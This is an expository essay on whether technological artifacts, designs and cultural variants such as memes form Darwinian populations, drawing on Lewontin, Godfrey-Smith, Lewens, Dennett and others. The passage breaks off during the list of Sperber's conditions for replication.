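# Whether technological artifacts and cultural variants form genuine Darwinian populations

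## What makes a population Darwinian

A Darwinian population is a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. A herd of antelopes is one. Its members differ in how fast they run, the faster ones tend to leave more young, and the young take after their parents, so the herd can become faster over many generations without anyone planning it. Axes, recipes and constitutions also vary. Some spread while others disappear, and later ones usually resemble earlier ones. Biologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such things also evolve by natural selection or whether the likeness is superficial.

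Charles Darwin thought that natural selection acts on at least one part of culture, language. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he quoted with approval the linguist Max Müller, who had described a struggle for life among the words and grammatical forms of every language, with the shorter and easier forms gaining ground. Darwin added that the survival of "certain favoured words in the struggle for existence is natural selection", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) he meant this as more than a metaphor. He thought that words compete for a place in human memory, which is limited, so a language that keeps gaining words must also lose some. He also thought that some words catch on just because they are new, which is in slight tension with Müller's view that the winners succeed by their own virtue.

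### Lewontin's three conditions

To say whether words or axes really qualify, one needs a list of what natural selection requires. The most cited list comes from a geneticist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (phenotypic variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
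3. How much parents contribute to future generations correlates with how much their offspring contribute (heritable fitness).

While all three hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will change.

An invented herd of ten antelopes, five fast and five slow, shows what each principle does. For simplicity, each one reproduces alone and then dies. Lions catch many of the slow ones early, so on average a fast antelope leaves three young and a slow one leaves one. The young are as fast or slow as their parents. The next generation has 15 fast antelopes and 5 slow ones, so the share of fast antelopes rises from 50% to 75%. One generation later, there are 45 fast antelopes and 5 slow ones, and the share is 90%.

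If all ten antelopes are fast, there is no variation, and the herd grows to thirty fast antelopes, changing only in size. If half are slow again but there are no lions, every antelope leaves two young, and the new herd of ten fast and ten slow is still half fast. Finally, if the lions return but speed depends on the pasture where a young antelope happens to grow up, parents no longer pass on their speed. Fast parents still produce fifteen of the twenty young, but if half the young get good pasture, on average only half of those fifteen are fast. The herd therefore stays at 50% fast on average, however long the lions keep killing slow antelopes.

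Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found a flaw in the wording of Lewontin's third condition, which requires fitness to be heritable. Suppose the lions leave for good after the first generation. Fast antelopes then have no advantage to pass on, so fitness is not heritable, but their share of the population has already risen from 50% to 75%. The condition should instead require the trait, here speed, to be heritable. Lewontin's later formulations require only that offspring resemble their parents, and Godfrey-Smith usually has one of these in mind when he discusses Lewontin's conditions.

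Even the corrected conditions do not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith gives a numerical example, after the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Twelve individuals fall into three equal classes with wealth scores of 2, 1.67 and 1.33. Two of the richest have two children each, two of the poorest have none, and everyone else has one. Wealth is strongly heritable. The slope of the line that best predicts a child's wealth from its parent's, a standard measure of heritability, is 0.74. But some children end up one class below their parents. The reproductive advantage of the rich alone would raise average wealth by about 0.11, but these drops in class lower it by the same amount, and the next generation again has four individuals in each class. Such cancellation is a curiosity in antelopes, but it could be routine in culture, because people often alter what they learn, and many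 of them may alter it in the same direction.

A population can also change by luck. If a flood drowns the valley where most of the slow antelopes are grazing, the share of fast antelopes rises, and speed is both variable and heritable, but we would not call this selection for speed. So Godfrey-Smith adds a causal requirement. He summarizes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation in its members' characteristics, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and offspring inherit it. This requirement can be hard to check for artifacts, because an axe design may spread because it cuts well or because the people who carried it had better boats.

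### Why the conditions mention neither genes nor organisms

It made no difference whether the young in the invented herd ran like their parents because they shared their genes or because they copied their mother's gait. Lewontin stated explicitly that his principles specify a correlation between parent and offspring but no mechanism, and that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from genes, other material in the cell, or culture.

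The members of a Darwinian population do not have to be organisms. Lewontin's best evidence for this was a set of experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule related to DNA. They put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The mixture produced more RNA, copying mistakes produced mutants, and under some conditions mutants that copied faster took over. One mutant could tolerate a chemical that slows copying. When the chemical was present, the mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original type in 4.1, though both doubled in 1.0 minute without it. The RNA met the three conditions for a Darwinian population even though nothing in the tube was alive by any ordinary standard. It also relied on the enzyme to copy it, which philosophers now call scaffolded reproduction.

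A population can be Darwinian without scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. So recipes could form a Darwinian population even if they don't compete for resources.

Lewontin warned that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection on molecules, groups and species but almost no direct evidence of it, and he found it remarkable that they accepted the idea so readily. That the conditions for selection could apply to some kind of thing, including axes, is a reason to investigate whether they do.

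### Populations first, individuals second

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith defines populations before individuals. A Darwinian population is a collection of particular things with the capacity to evolve by natural selection, and a Darwinian individual is any member of one. Abrantes quotes the book on this point in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*: "The population-level concept comes first."

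This definition does not exclude an axe for lacking a metabolism or a recipe for lacking a body. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discussed the book in a symposium also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Dennett's list of candidate populations there includes the cells in one body, the chromosomes in one cell and, perhaps, the songs on the hit parade.

Anyone who claims that recipes evolve has to specify which collection of things forms the population, and Abrantes draws two different answers from Godfrey-Smith's book. Manioc, for example, is a root that is poisonous unless the cook prepares it properly. If families with a good method of preparing it raise more children, and the children learn the method at home, the method spreads by natural selection, but the members of the population are people. The method is one of their traits, as speed is a trait of antelopes,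 and Godfrey-Smith regards this as an ordinary application of evolutionary theory. If neighbours instead copy the method from one another, regardless of who has more children, the methods themselves may form the population, with each cook's version descending from the version she learned from. A method is a Darwinian individual only when methods form the population. Both answers also have a group-level form, in which the members are whole communities or whole bundles of practices.

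In *Cultural selection*, Lewens notes that theorists could assign cultural fitness to visible tools and behaviours, to ideas in people's heads, or to people as role models. He sees no harm in this variety so long as each theorist is explicit about the choice. Theorists who study artifacts can also choose between the particular axe, which is made and eventually breaks, and the design that many axes share.

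### Minimal, paradigm and marginal cases

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and Godfrey-Smith deliberately keeps them that way. His minimal concept requires only that members vary in ways that affect their reproduction, and that offspring inherit part of the variation. A population can meet these requirements and never produce anything as intricate as an eye, so he grades the populations that qualify. Paradigm cases can produce complex adaptations, while marginal cases meet the conditions weakly or only in part. There is no sharp line between them, and a population's grade depends on several features, of which three matter most for culture.

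One factor is the fidelity of inheritance. If offspring resemble their parents only loosely, copying mistakes destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them. A kayak design, for example, will not improve over ten generations if every learner half forgets it. Fidelity need not be perfect, and whether selection needs exact copies, or replicators, is a separate dispute.

How Darwinian a population is also depends on how smoothly small changes in its members affect their success. A slightly heavier axe head is probably slightly better or slightly worse, so many small changes can add up to a large improvement. If small changes have large and erratic effects, a population gets stuck on whatever works tolerably well, because every route to something better passes through variants that fail. Constitutions may be like this, with one altered clause bringing down the whole arrangement,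 but that is a guess and would need checking.

Another criterion is whether differences in success come from the members' own properties or from luck and position. The surroundings always matter to some extent, as when the mutant RNA had an advantage only with the inhibiting chemical in the tube, but the winners must also differ from the losers in their own properties. Cells in an animal's body often fail this test. A germ-line cell can have descendants in the next generation and a skin cell cannot, because of where they sit in the body. A review of Godfrey-Smith's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers a cultural parallel, a tune that does well because its publisher can pay for distribution and advertising. When success depends entirely on such external factors, the population changes by drift.

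Godfrey-Smith expects much of culture to score badly on the criteria for a Darwinian population, though some parts may do better than others. He doubts that Darwinism will unify or transform the social sciences. He thinks a cultural process stops being Darwinian when people combine too many sources too cleverly, because no offspring then resembles any particular parent.

Dennett argues that calling a population marginally Darwinian does not amount to denying that it is Darwinian. Therapsids, the animals through which reptiles gave rise to mammals, were as real as either group, and he thinks it more useful to know which Darwinian features a borderline population has than to rule it in or out. The more serious worry seems to be that the standard is so low that meeting it means little. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that one can always define "Darwinian"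 to cover the cultural case at hand, and that what matters is how useful the description is. Grading populations by how Darwinian they are helps here because it lets us make predictions. If recipes have low fidelity, for instance, selection among them should not be able to build up long series of improvements, and if such series occur, something else must be producing them.

### Descent, selection and individuality

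In much of the dispute about culture, writers conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether culture changes by descent with modification, whether selection causes the change, and whether the things selected are individuals.

There is little dispute that cultural achievements descend from earlier ones. James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins, who used a technique that Dorothy Hodgkin had refined before them, and William Henry and Lawrence Bragg before her. Lewens uses this history to illustrate a pattern of descent in which each achievement modifies earlier ones. But he distinguishes the pattern from the process that produces it. Suppose a boatbuilder makes one kayak a year, thinks about its faults, burns it and builds a better one. If all her kayaks had been kept and lined up in a museum, they would look like a series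 of fossils. But only one kayak existed at a time, so none ever outcompeted another. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that all good design comes from blind trial and selection at some point, would look for the selection among the ideas in her head or in the history of her rules of thumb. Even if he is right, the population that evolved would consist of ideas or rules of thumb rather than kayaks.

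Darwin's own practice fits this separation. Lewens points out that in *The Descent of Man*, Darwin describes the improvement of moral rules as gradual and cumulative but does not attribute it to selection. In Darwin's account, selection among individuals and tribes shaped the social instincts, but reasoning, language and shared experience then improved the rules.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, make the distinction finer with four nested frames. The first and widest treats culture as a population of items of different types whose frequencies can change. The second covers cases where earlier frequencies largely explain later ones, the third covers those that also have variation, heritability and fitness differences, and the fourth covers those where copying secures the heritability. They think that cultural evolution always fits the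 second frame but only sometimes the third. There is also disagreement about how much the leading theorists of culture claim. Lewens has read dual-inheritance theory, which treats genes and culture as two interacting channels of inheritance, as population thinking that does not claim cultural items evolve by natural selection. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, accepts this reading for some of the theory's models but rejects it for the theory as a whole.

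The manioc families show that the question of individuality can have a different answer from the other two. Their method descends with modification, and selection spreads it, but the individuals are the families' members. A home cook who tries forty recipes and keeps five has selected among them, but if nobody learns them from her, no recipe has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith calls the equivalent among organisms culling, and treats it as part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it.

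In 1999 Lewontin and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection. This does not strictly contradict what Lewontin wrote in 1970, since organisms can inherit a trait culturally without cultural items having offspring of their own, but it denies the more ambitious claim that cultural items themselves form Darwinian populations. Three objections to that claim are common. New cultural variants often come from learning or foresight (guided variation), so they may be improvements before selection acts on them. Learners often average what they take from several people (blending inheritance), which could use up the variation that selection needs. Makers also borrow freely across traditions, so artifacts may have no separate lineages along which improvements could build up.

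## Whether tools, designs and beliefs reproduce

The objections from guided variation, blending and borrowing all concern how cultural items pass on their traits, so they matter only if cultural items have offspring. Many people would say they don't, because a hammer, unlike an antelope, does not produce others of its kind, and a recipe left in a drawer does not copy itself.

As an argument against Darwinian populations of artifacts, this has three premises:

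1. Things can evolve by natural selection only if they reproduce.
2. A thing reproduces only if it makes new things of its own kind.
3. Hammers do not make hammers. People make them.

It follows that hammers cannot evolve by natural selection, although the people who make them can. A similar argument applies to beliefs and skills, because a belief spreads only when somebody learns it, and the learner's brain produces the new copy.

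Fracchia and Lewontin also denied that culture in general has any counterpart of biological reproduction. But their main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that forcing culture into an evolutionary scheme leaves out social power and the particular history of each society, which in their view explain most cultural change. Suppose a trading company buys only one style of kayak, and soon every builder on the coast makes that style. A biologist could call the style fit, but the explanation is the company's power over the builders, and a historian could give it without mentioning fitness. Unlike the argument that hammers are too passive to reproduce, this objection would hold even if kayaks did reproduce, because it concerns how much we learn by counting offspring.

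### Selection without offspring

One could resist the hammer argument by denying that selection needs reproduction. George Price, who devised a general equation for selection in the 1970s, meant it to cover even a shopper who keeps some apples from a batch and throws the rest away. Lewens recounts Price's oddest example, in which the composer Musorgsky visited an exhibition of 400 works by his late friend Victor Hartman and turned 11 of them into ten pieces of music. Price counted this as selection among the pictures and suggested measuring a picture's success by how many bars of music it led to.

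Carpenters select hammers in Price's sense, as does a home cook who keeps five recipes out of forty. But if Musorgsky had chosen to set to music the pictures that hung nearest the door, his music could not have inherited a place near the door, so no further round of selection could have built on his choice. Price's definition helps measure how strongly somebody sorts things, but sorting things doesn't make them a Darwinian population.

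Things that last a long time are a harder case. *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (MacIntyre 2015) describes how a footpath stays open because people walk on it, and people walk on it because it is there, though hardly any of them intend to maintain it. Godfrey-Smith allows that persistence can partly stand in for reproduction, because a thing that survives can change into something new, but he calls this a weaker link than differential reproduction. In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Dennett complains that Godfrey-Smith gives no grounds for calling it weaker. Dennett thinks that before life began, some chemical networks lasted longer or grew faster than others, and that this prepared the way for proper reproduction. One possible ground is that ten copies of a good kayak can change in ten different ways at once, and builders can then copy the best of them, whereas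 a single path can change in only one way at a time. So premise 1 seems right for the kind of evolution that matters here, even if something more primitive can happen without offspring.

### Reproduction with outside help

Premise 2 is false if viruses reproduce. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers. A bacterium that splits in two is a simple reproducer because it uses its own machinery. A human being is a collective reproducer, whose parts are cells that can themselves reproduce. Viruses and chromosomes are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves. The infected cell, not the virus, builds new viruses from the old one's genetic material, much as a smith might copy the shape of an old hammer to make a new one. Yet viruses evolve by natural selection, as the spread of drug-resistant strains shows. Dennett and colleagues add mitochondria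 to the list of scaffolded reproducers and, "for those who take them seriously", memes.

A copied hammer contains no metal from the old one, but that alone doesn't stop it from being the old one's offspring, because a parent doesn't have to contribute any of its own matter. A prion, for example, is a misfolded protein that makes existing proteins misfold in the same way, and it gives them only its shape. Godfrey-Smith accepts prions as parents and offspring, calls such reproduction formal as opposed to material, and says that it can be a basis for Darwinian evolution.

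Dennett asked Godfrey-Smith to consider a more extreme case. A couple, Herb and Alice, have their genomes sequenced, and a computer shuffles the two sequences as sexual reproduction would. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA from scratch and puts it into a human egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the baby, Hal, is the offspring of Herb and Alice. A few days later, in May 2010, the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome. "Here is little Hal," Godfrey-Smith wrote to Dennett, adding that the bacterium had a formal parent and a material parent. By the same reasoning, a copied hammer can have a formal parent without having a material one.

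Unlike a cell, a smith can refuse to copy a hammer, or can improve it while copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cao (2020) for the general point that social transmission involves agents who recognize, reconstruct and pass on traits if and when they choose. The freedom to refuse doesn't rule out reproduction, since a dog breeder can also refuse to let two dogs mate, and the puppies of those that do mate still have parents. The freedom to reconstruct is more of a problem, because a hammer's resemblance to its model passes through the smith's mind, while a puppy's resemblance to its parents doesn't pass through the breeder's. In a meeting comment recorded in Cognition and Culture's *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, Godfrey-Smith considered the view that people always reconstruct what they learn, guided by psychological structures they already have. He thought that some accounts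 of this kind seem hostile to a Darwinian view of culture but aren't really.

He counts a process as reproduction only if structure in the parent leads to similar structure in the offspring, however indirectly. For a tool such as a hammer, one test is whether the new one would have come out differently if the old one had been different. When a smith copies the hammer on the bench, and would have copied a longer claw if it had had one, the old hammer is a parent. But a smith who has handled hundreds of hammers may work from a general idea of what a hammer is like. Changing any one of those hundreds would not have changed the new hammer, so none of them is its parent, although it resembles nearly all of them. Factory hammers fail the test more clearly because they take their shape from a die rather than from earlier hammers. A thousand of them can be siblings without any having offspring.

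So being passive doesn't exclude a tool from reproducing, but lacking an identifiable parent does, and a great many tools probably lack one.

### How to recognize a parent

Lewens uses a story about two inventors to show how hard it can be to identify an artifact's parents. Shy Simon invents an excellent gadget that nobody notices, while Outgoing Oswald invents a mediocre one that everybody notices. People look at Oswald's gadget, think they could do much better, and build something just like Simon's, because that design is cheap, intuitive and useful. The new gadgets resemble Simon's but cannot descend from it, since their makers never saw it. They exist partly because of Oswald's gadget, which they don't resemble at all. If we call them offspring of Oswald's gadget, it has enormous reproductive success but no inheritance at all, and Lewens thinks this exaggerates Oswald's role.

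A trait can also spread with hardly any parents. Lewens imagines a way of pressing several keys at once so obvious that everyone works it out alone as soon as they get a computer. A graph of its users would look just like one for a technique that people teach one another.

We can establish which antelopes are a calf's parents without asking whether it resembles them, so we can trace a slow calf to fast parents. With tools, resemblance is often the main evidence of descent. El Mouden and colleagues (2013) define cultural descent in terms of the trait itself, so that one person is another's cultural ancestor if the first person's value of a trait influenced the second person's. Lewens objects that this definition conflates the number of offspring with how closely they resemble the parent, two quantities that must be kept separate in Price's mathematics.

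The test for hammers has the same defect. If a smith tries to copy a hammer but the result bears no resemblance to the original, the test will classify it as no offspring, rather than as offspring that inherited nothing. This excludes the worst failures of inheritance, so tools seem to be copied more faithfully than they are. Evidence of copying that doesn't depend on likeness helps, such as a receipt for the tool that the smith bought as a model, or a record of who was apprenticed to whom.

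### Four kinds of candidate

Four kinds of thing might be the members of a Darwinian population in culture, and each requires its own account of birth and parenthood.

| Member | Birth | Parents | Offspring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person who carries a cultural trait | A mother has a child | The child's biological parents | Sons and daughters |
| A cultural variant, such as one builder's know-how | Somebody learns it | The version or versions that the learner drew on | Versions that other people learn from it |
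| A particular artifact | A maker finishes it | The artifact that served as the model | Artifacts that makers model on it |
| A design | Somebody alters a design enough to produce a new one | The design or designs that they altered | Designs that people derive from it |

If the members of the population are people, who clearly reproduce, then a kayak is one of their traits, like the manioc families' method, and it can be very well adapted without reproducing. In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Sterelny gives the example of the bullhorn acacia, a tree that houses and feeds the ants that guard it. He thinks selection has built the tree and ants into an adapted unit. But the tree and the ants reproduce separately, and the combination has no offspring of its own, except perhaps in a marginal sense. Godfrey-Smith agrees, so neither would treat how well a kayak works as evidence that kayaks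 reproduce.

It is less clear what a cultural variant is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Richerson and Boyd, two leading theorists of cultural evolution, define culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. They use "information" to mean any mental state acquired in this way that can affect behaviour, but they also write that artifacts store some of it. If variants are mental states, a kayak is only a means of passing know-how from one builder to another, but if they also include marks on paper and shapes in wood, the population contains very different kinds of things.

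Godfrey-Smith's example is the use of a turntable as a musical instrument. One person starts doing it, and a few others see or hear it and do the same. He says it is not quite accurate to call the first person's behaviour the parent of theirs, but something close to this is true. The imitators have acquired a disposition. Dennett answers that if a prion can be a parent by inducing a change of shape, inducing a disposition should count as parenthood too.

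A variant can also have several parents, which Godfrey-Smith accepts. Dennett describes how a child might pick up a word after hearing it three times, first as a distinctive sound, then as a familiar one, and then in a recognizable context. The three utterances together produce one copy of the word in the child's head. There must be some limit to this, and Godfrey-Smith looks for it in the rules that people follow when they learn. Abrantes reports his view that a population of behaviours can be Darwinian if people imitate their most successful neighbour, but not if they adopt whatever behaviour is most common. An observer could identify the particular person being imitated in the first case, whereas in the second people respond to how many others share a behaviour.

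Particular artifacts have parents when they pass the hammer test. Written plans, recipe cards and printed manuals are also particular artifacts, since they are material things that people copy.

Designs are the strangest candidates, because a design is a pattern and has no location. Godfrey-Smith holds that Darwinian individuals are particular material things. Even a gene, if it is an individual at all, is a strand of DNA, and a second copy is a second individual. Dennett follows the biologist George Williams in regarding a gene as the information that the strand carries, just as a poem is distinct from the ink on any one page. Dennett can therefore treat a drawing of a kayak, the boat itself and a memory of it as copies of one design, while Godfrey-Smith sees three objects of different kinds and asks only which gave rise to which. Godfrey-Smith would presumably say that a design is more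 like a species than an animal, because another boat built to the same design is only a new member, and it would take a change of design to produce something comparable to a new species.

### Counting people or counting variants

Godfrey-Smith's choice between counting people and counting variants matters most when a trait is good for one and bad for the other. Lewens imagines an appealing form of religious celibacy. A celibate preacher who makes fifty converts has no children, but the belief has fifty offspring. In the opposite case, a skill in preparing medicines saves lives but is so hard to learn that only the experts' own children have time to learn it. The experts leave more descendants than their neighbours, but few people outside the family learn the skill.

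If we treat people as the members of the population, as with the manioc families, parents are easy to identify and we don't have to decide whether an idea is a thing. But this leaves out most of the ways culture spreads, because, as Abrantes points out, only transmission from parents to their children counts as inheritance in this kind of population. If every adult in a village learned to build kayaks from a visiting stranger, the village would change without any births, and that change would not count as inheritance.

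If we count variants, the stranger's visit is a burst of reproduction. But then we must accept that variants exist as separate items, each with a beginning and with parents that are identifiable in principle. Godfrey-Smith calls this idea strange, and says that some ways of talking about cultural traits can hide its strangeness by making ideas sound more concrete than they are. He doesn't require variants to be replicators, so counting them leaves open whether ideas are copied as exactly as genes are.

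Another way of counting mixes the two. Birch and Heyes (2021), whom Lewens discusses, distinguish a kind of cultural selection in which the most successful people are those who attract the most learners. The parents in this count are people, and their offspring are their pupils. A pupil can be older than the teacher and can have a dozen teachers, and two friends who teach each other different skills are each other's parents. These differences from biological parenthood don't make the count illegitimate, but a theorist who switches between counting children, pupils and ideas without saying so can easily mistake the success of one for the success of another.

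### Three theories of what technology inherits

Theorists of technology have also chosen different things as the members of the population. *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (Brey 2008) compares the theories of the historian George Basalla, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and the anthropologist Robert Aunger.

Basalla's *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) centres on artifacts, likening a type of artifact to a species and each particular artifact to a member of it. Makers model new artifacts on earlier ones and so pass down their form. Economic, military, social and cultural pressures then affect which artifacts people choose to reproduce. Brey says the main difference from biology is that "artifacts do not reproduce; they are reproduced by human makers." This difference seems less important than it sounds, because viruses are likewise reproduced by cells. The weakness in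 Basalla's account is instead that successive generations resemble one another whether or not any particular artifact served as a model. The thousandth hammer from a die resembles the first without being modelled on it, so the resemblance is no reason to call it a descendant.

Mokyr thinks artifacts are the wrong unit to study. People can find a better way to wash their hands, train an animal or steer by the stars without making any new object, and many objects are meaningless without instructions for using them. He therefore studies techniques, meaning sets of instructions for getting something done. Techniques are based on what he calls useful knowledge, which includes everything from scientific laws to engineers' rules of thumb. In his analogy, useful knowledge is the genotype and techniques are the phenotype. For example, the old theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily humours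 gave rise to the techniques of bleeding and purging patients.

The analogy is loose, as Mokyr admits. A gene and the trait it produces belong to one organism, but a person can master a technique while the knowledge behind it is in someone else's head, in a library, or lost. An apprentice could learn to bleed patients by watching, without ever hearing about humours. The technique, the supposed phenotype, would then have reproduced without the knowledge, the supposed genotype, which makes it hard to see what the genotype contributes. Mokyr also says that a technique reproduces when the same person decides to use it again. That seems to confuse reproduction with persistence, since a cook who makes the same soup every Monday still has only one recipe for it.

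In *The Electric Meme* (2002), Aunger treats memes as structures in the brain, and claims that memes and artifacts both evolve, as two lines of inheritance that influence each other. People try out versions of an artifact in their minds before they build one, and the finished artifact can alter their ideas or prompt new ones. An artifact may be the visible expression of a meme, a vehicle that carries it, a template for signals, or occasionally a replicator itself, as a computer virus is. Allowing for several roles probably matches the facts better than assigning only one, but anyone counting offspring has to know which role an artifact has at the time. Aunger also concedes that there were still no precise models of how memes and artifacts interact.

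Brey classifies Basalla's theory as weakly analogous to biological evolution and the other two as strongly analogous. He checks each theory against six principles. Three are versions of Lewontin's conditions, and all three theories include them. The others are that inheritance works through genes, that new variants come from mutation and recombination, and that variation and selection are blind. To be strongly analogous, a theory must include the first three principles and a counterpart of at least one of the others. Mokyr's theory therefore ranks above Basalla's largely because it has a counterpart of genes. But Lewontin's conditions don't mention genes, so this is a reason to call Mokyr's theory more like genetics, not more Darwinian. Brey also accepts, without testing it, each theorist's claim that something in technology has offspring.

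Lewens had attacked that assumption in his book *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004). According to MacIntyre, his most notable objection to theories of technological evolution is that they lack a robust account of how artifacts reproduce, and without one there is no genuine transmission. MacIntyre rejects memes as the missing account and prefers one he finds in Boyd and Richerson, in which technologies evolve because people selectively retain cultural traits over time. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that technology evolves. However, in Boyd and Richerson's account people inherit traits by learning from one another, so it supports the claim that builders' know-how reproduces better than the claim that boats do. Showing that boats have offspring would require looking at how they were built.

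### Copying the boat and copying the plans

Dennett and Godfrey-Smith debated a similar question using the example of a stolen submarine design. In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Dennett says that a spy could photocopy the blueprints, send them in code or memorize them, and that we could know the design had reached the enemy without knowing how. He concludes that re-creating a structure transfers information. Godfrey-Smith replies that the spy might instead smuggle out one crucial part, from which the enemy's engineers could work out the rest. They would have re-created the submarine without anyone sending them a description of it. Godfrey-Smith had earlier imagined organisms that inherit in this way, receiving samples of their parents' proteins and making new ones from them, with no DNA to specify the proteins.

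Kayak builders can work from written plans or copy a finished boat. Suppose a workshop builds kayaks from written plans, and one of them has a crooked stern because the wood warped. A builder from another workshop buys that boat, measures it, and uses it as the model for each of three new kayaks. All three have crooked sterns. She cannot tell from the finished boat in what order the first workshop fitted the ribs, so she works out her own order.

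Now suppose she never buys the boat. She copies the rival's plans by hand and builds three kayaks from the copy. Their sterns are straight, and she fits the ribs in the rival's order, which the plans specify. But she has misread one measurement, so all three boats are slightly too long.

| Member | New members when she copies the boat | New members when she copies the plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | None | None |
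| Know-how in a builder's head | One. Its parent is the rival's know-how, if influence through a boat is enough | One. Its parent is the rival's know-how, by way of the plans |
| Kayaks | Three, all offspring of the bought boat | Three, but no kayak is their parent |
| Written plans | None | One, the offspring of the rival's plans |
| Designs | None, or one if a crooked stern makes a new design | None, or one if the extra length makes a new design |

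The builder makes three boats in both stories, but the bought kayak with the crooked stern has three offspring in one and none in the other. It has three only because she used it as the model for each new boat. If she had instead copied each new boat to make the next, the bought kayak would have had one child, one grandchild and one great-grandchild.

The method of copying also determines which variations selection could spread. If builders copy existing kayaks, a crooked stern that happens to steer better can be passed on, and so can a dent or a bad repair. If they copy plans, an accidental improvement to one kayak is lost when that kayak rots, and only changes to the plans survive. Kayaks built from plans still vary in form and performance, but their accidental differences are not heritable. In that case, the plans could be Darwinian individuals, and the kayaks' performance would only be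 evidence of the plans' quality.

Basalla's theory fits the copied boat very well, because the builder models three artifacts on an earlier one. It fits the copied plans less well, since the new kayaks resemble the rival's only because both came from the same instructions. By Mokyr's rule, the technique would reproduce each time she used it, so it would reproduce three times in either story, although she learned it once. Aunger would track her ideas and the boats together, and he could treat the written plans as a separate template.

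Real builders can also switch methods. A builder who has copied the crooked boat might draw up plans from it, making the crooked stern part of the written design. Godfrey-Smith once imagined an organism that works in roughly this way, breaking down its genes after growing up and rebuilding them from its proteins just before it reproduces. Sterelny objected that the machinery for reading a folded protein back into a sequence would have to be fantastically complicated, and Godfrey-Smith agrees that such an organism is probably impossible. A boatbuilder can do the equivalent with just a measuring stick and some paper. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that ancestry among living things runs in one direction and its modes are stable. Kayak builders can change the mode whenever they find it convenient, so the boats may be the Darwinian individuals for one generation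 of builders and the plans for the next.

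## Memes, and whether selection needs exact copying

The builder who copied the crooked stern measured her model carefully, but most people learn less exactly. According to the theory of memetics, selection can act on what they learn only if faithful copying happens somewhere in the process. Memes are the things that people supposedly copy.

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Most of the book is about genes, but Dawkins thought that evolution depended on replicators of some kind, not necessarily DNA. In 1978 he defined a replicator as anything that interacts with the world in such a way that copies of it arise. He proposed that human culture had produced a new kind of replicator, and his examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. He described memes as "leaping from brain to brain" by imitation, in a broad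 sense.

Aunger, in his *Introduction* to the collection *Darwinizing Culture* (2000), traces the idea of memes through Dawkins's later work. By 1982 Dawkins was defining a meme as a unit of information in a brain, so a pot is only an effect of a meme, as a wing is an effect of genes. By 1987 he was warning that people could take the analogy with genes too far.

Copying leads to selection only if something makes some replicators spread faster than others. The philosopher David Hull called the things that do this interactors. In a herd of antelopes, the genes are replicators and the antelopes are interactors. Fast antelopes escape the lions, and their genes become more common. Kayak-building know-how might likewise be a replicator and the kayak an interactor, if builders whose kayaks stay upright survive to teach others. One thing can play both roles, as the RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes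 did.

Hull used this distinction to answer the charge that cultural evolution is Lamarckian because people pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives. As Aunger summarizes his answer, memes correspond to genes, so someone who learns a word has acquired a new replicator, and passing it on is not Lamarckian. This answer works only if memeticists can identify the replicators, and they disagree about which things those are. Gatherer, a memeticist with behaviourist leanings, held that memes are the behaviours and artifacts themselves, partly because researchers can count them and partly because he doubted that brains contain replicating structures. He therefore treated making a pot as the counterpart of a gene, whereas Dawkins in 1982 treated it as the counterpart of a bodily trait such as a wing.

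In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2018) defines a meme as "that which is imitated". She thinks memes became a second replicator when our ancestors learned to imitate sounds and actions. She has also argued that the human brain grew large because of the pressure to produce better memes. Her definition makes memes easy to find, but imitation can be very inexact. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White complains that memeticists who rely on imitation keep the word "replication" but give up the concept, which he takes to mean perfect copying.

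Dennett did much to popularize memes in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), but the same book raises serious doubts about a science of them. Memes mutate often and mix in the mind, and people alter them on purpose. Clever people in similar circumstances also think of the same memes independently. Dennett's view that copies of one design can exist in different media adds another difficulty, because a recipe in a cook's brain and the same recipe on a card don't share a physical pattern the way two copies of a gene do. Aunger replies that such doubts are factual claims that hardly anyone had tested.

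### The argument for memes

Memeticists rarely point to a meme in a brain. Their case rests mostly on an argument about what selection requires:

1. Selection can build up adaptations only if there are replicators, since otherwise improvements would be lost in copying.
2. Selection has built up adaptations in culture, such as the kayak.
3. So culture contains replicators, and we can call them memes.

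The conclusion follows, so anyone who doubts that culture is full of replicators has to reject one of the premises.

Folktales and styles of pottery stay recognizable for generations. *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (Sperber 2000) argues that this doesn't show that people copy them faithfully, because the stability is itself what needs explaining. A tale might stay the same because each teller copies the last one, or for some other reason.

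### Sperber's test for replication

Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, proposed three conditions for saying that B replicates A:

1. A must be among the causes of B.
2. B must resemble A in the relevant respects.
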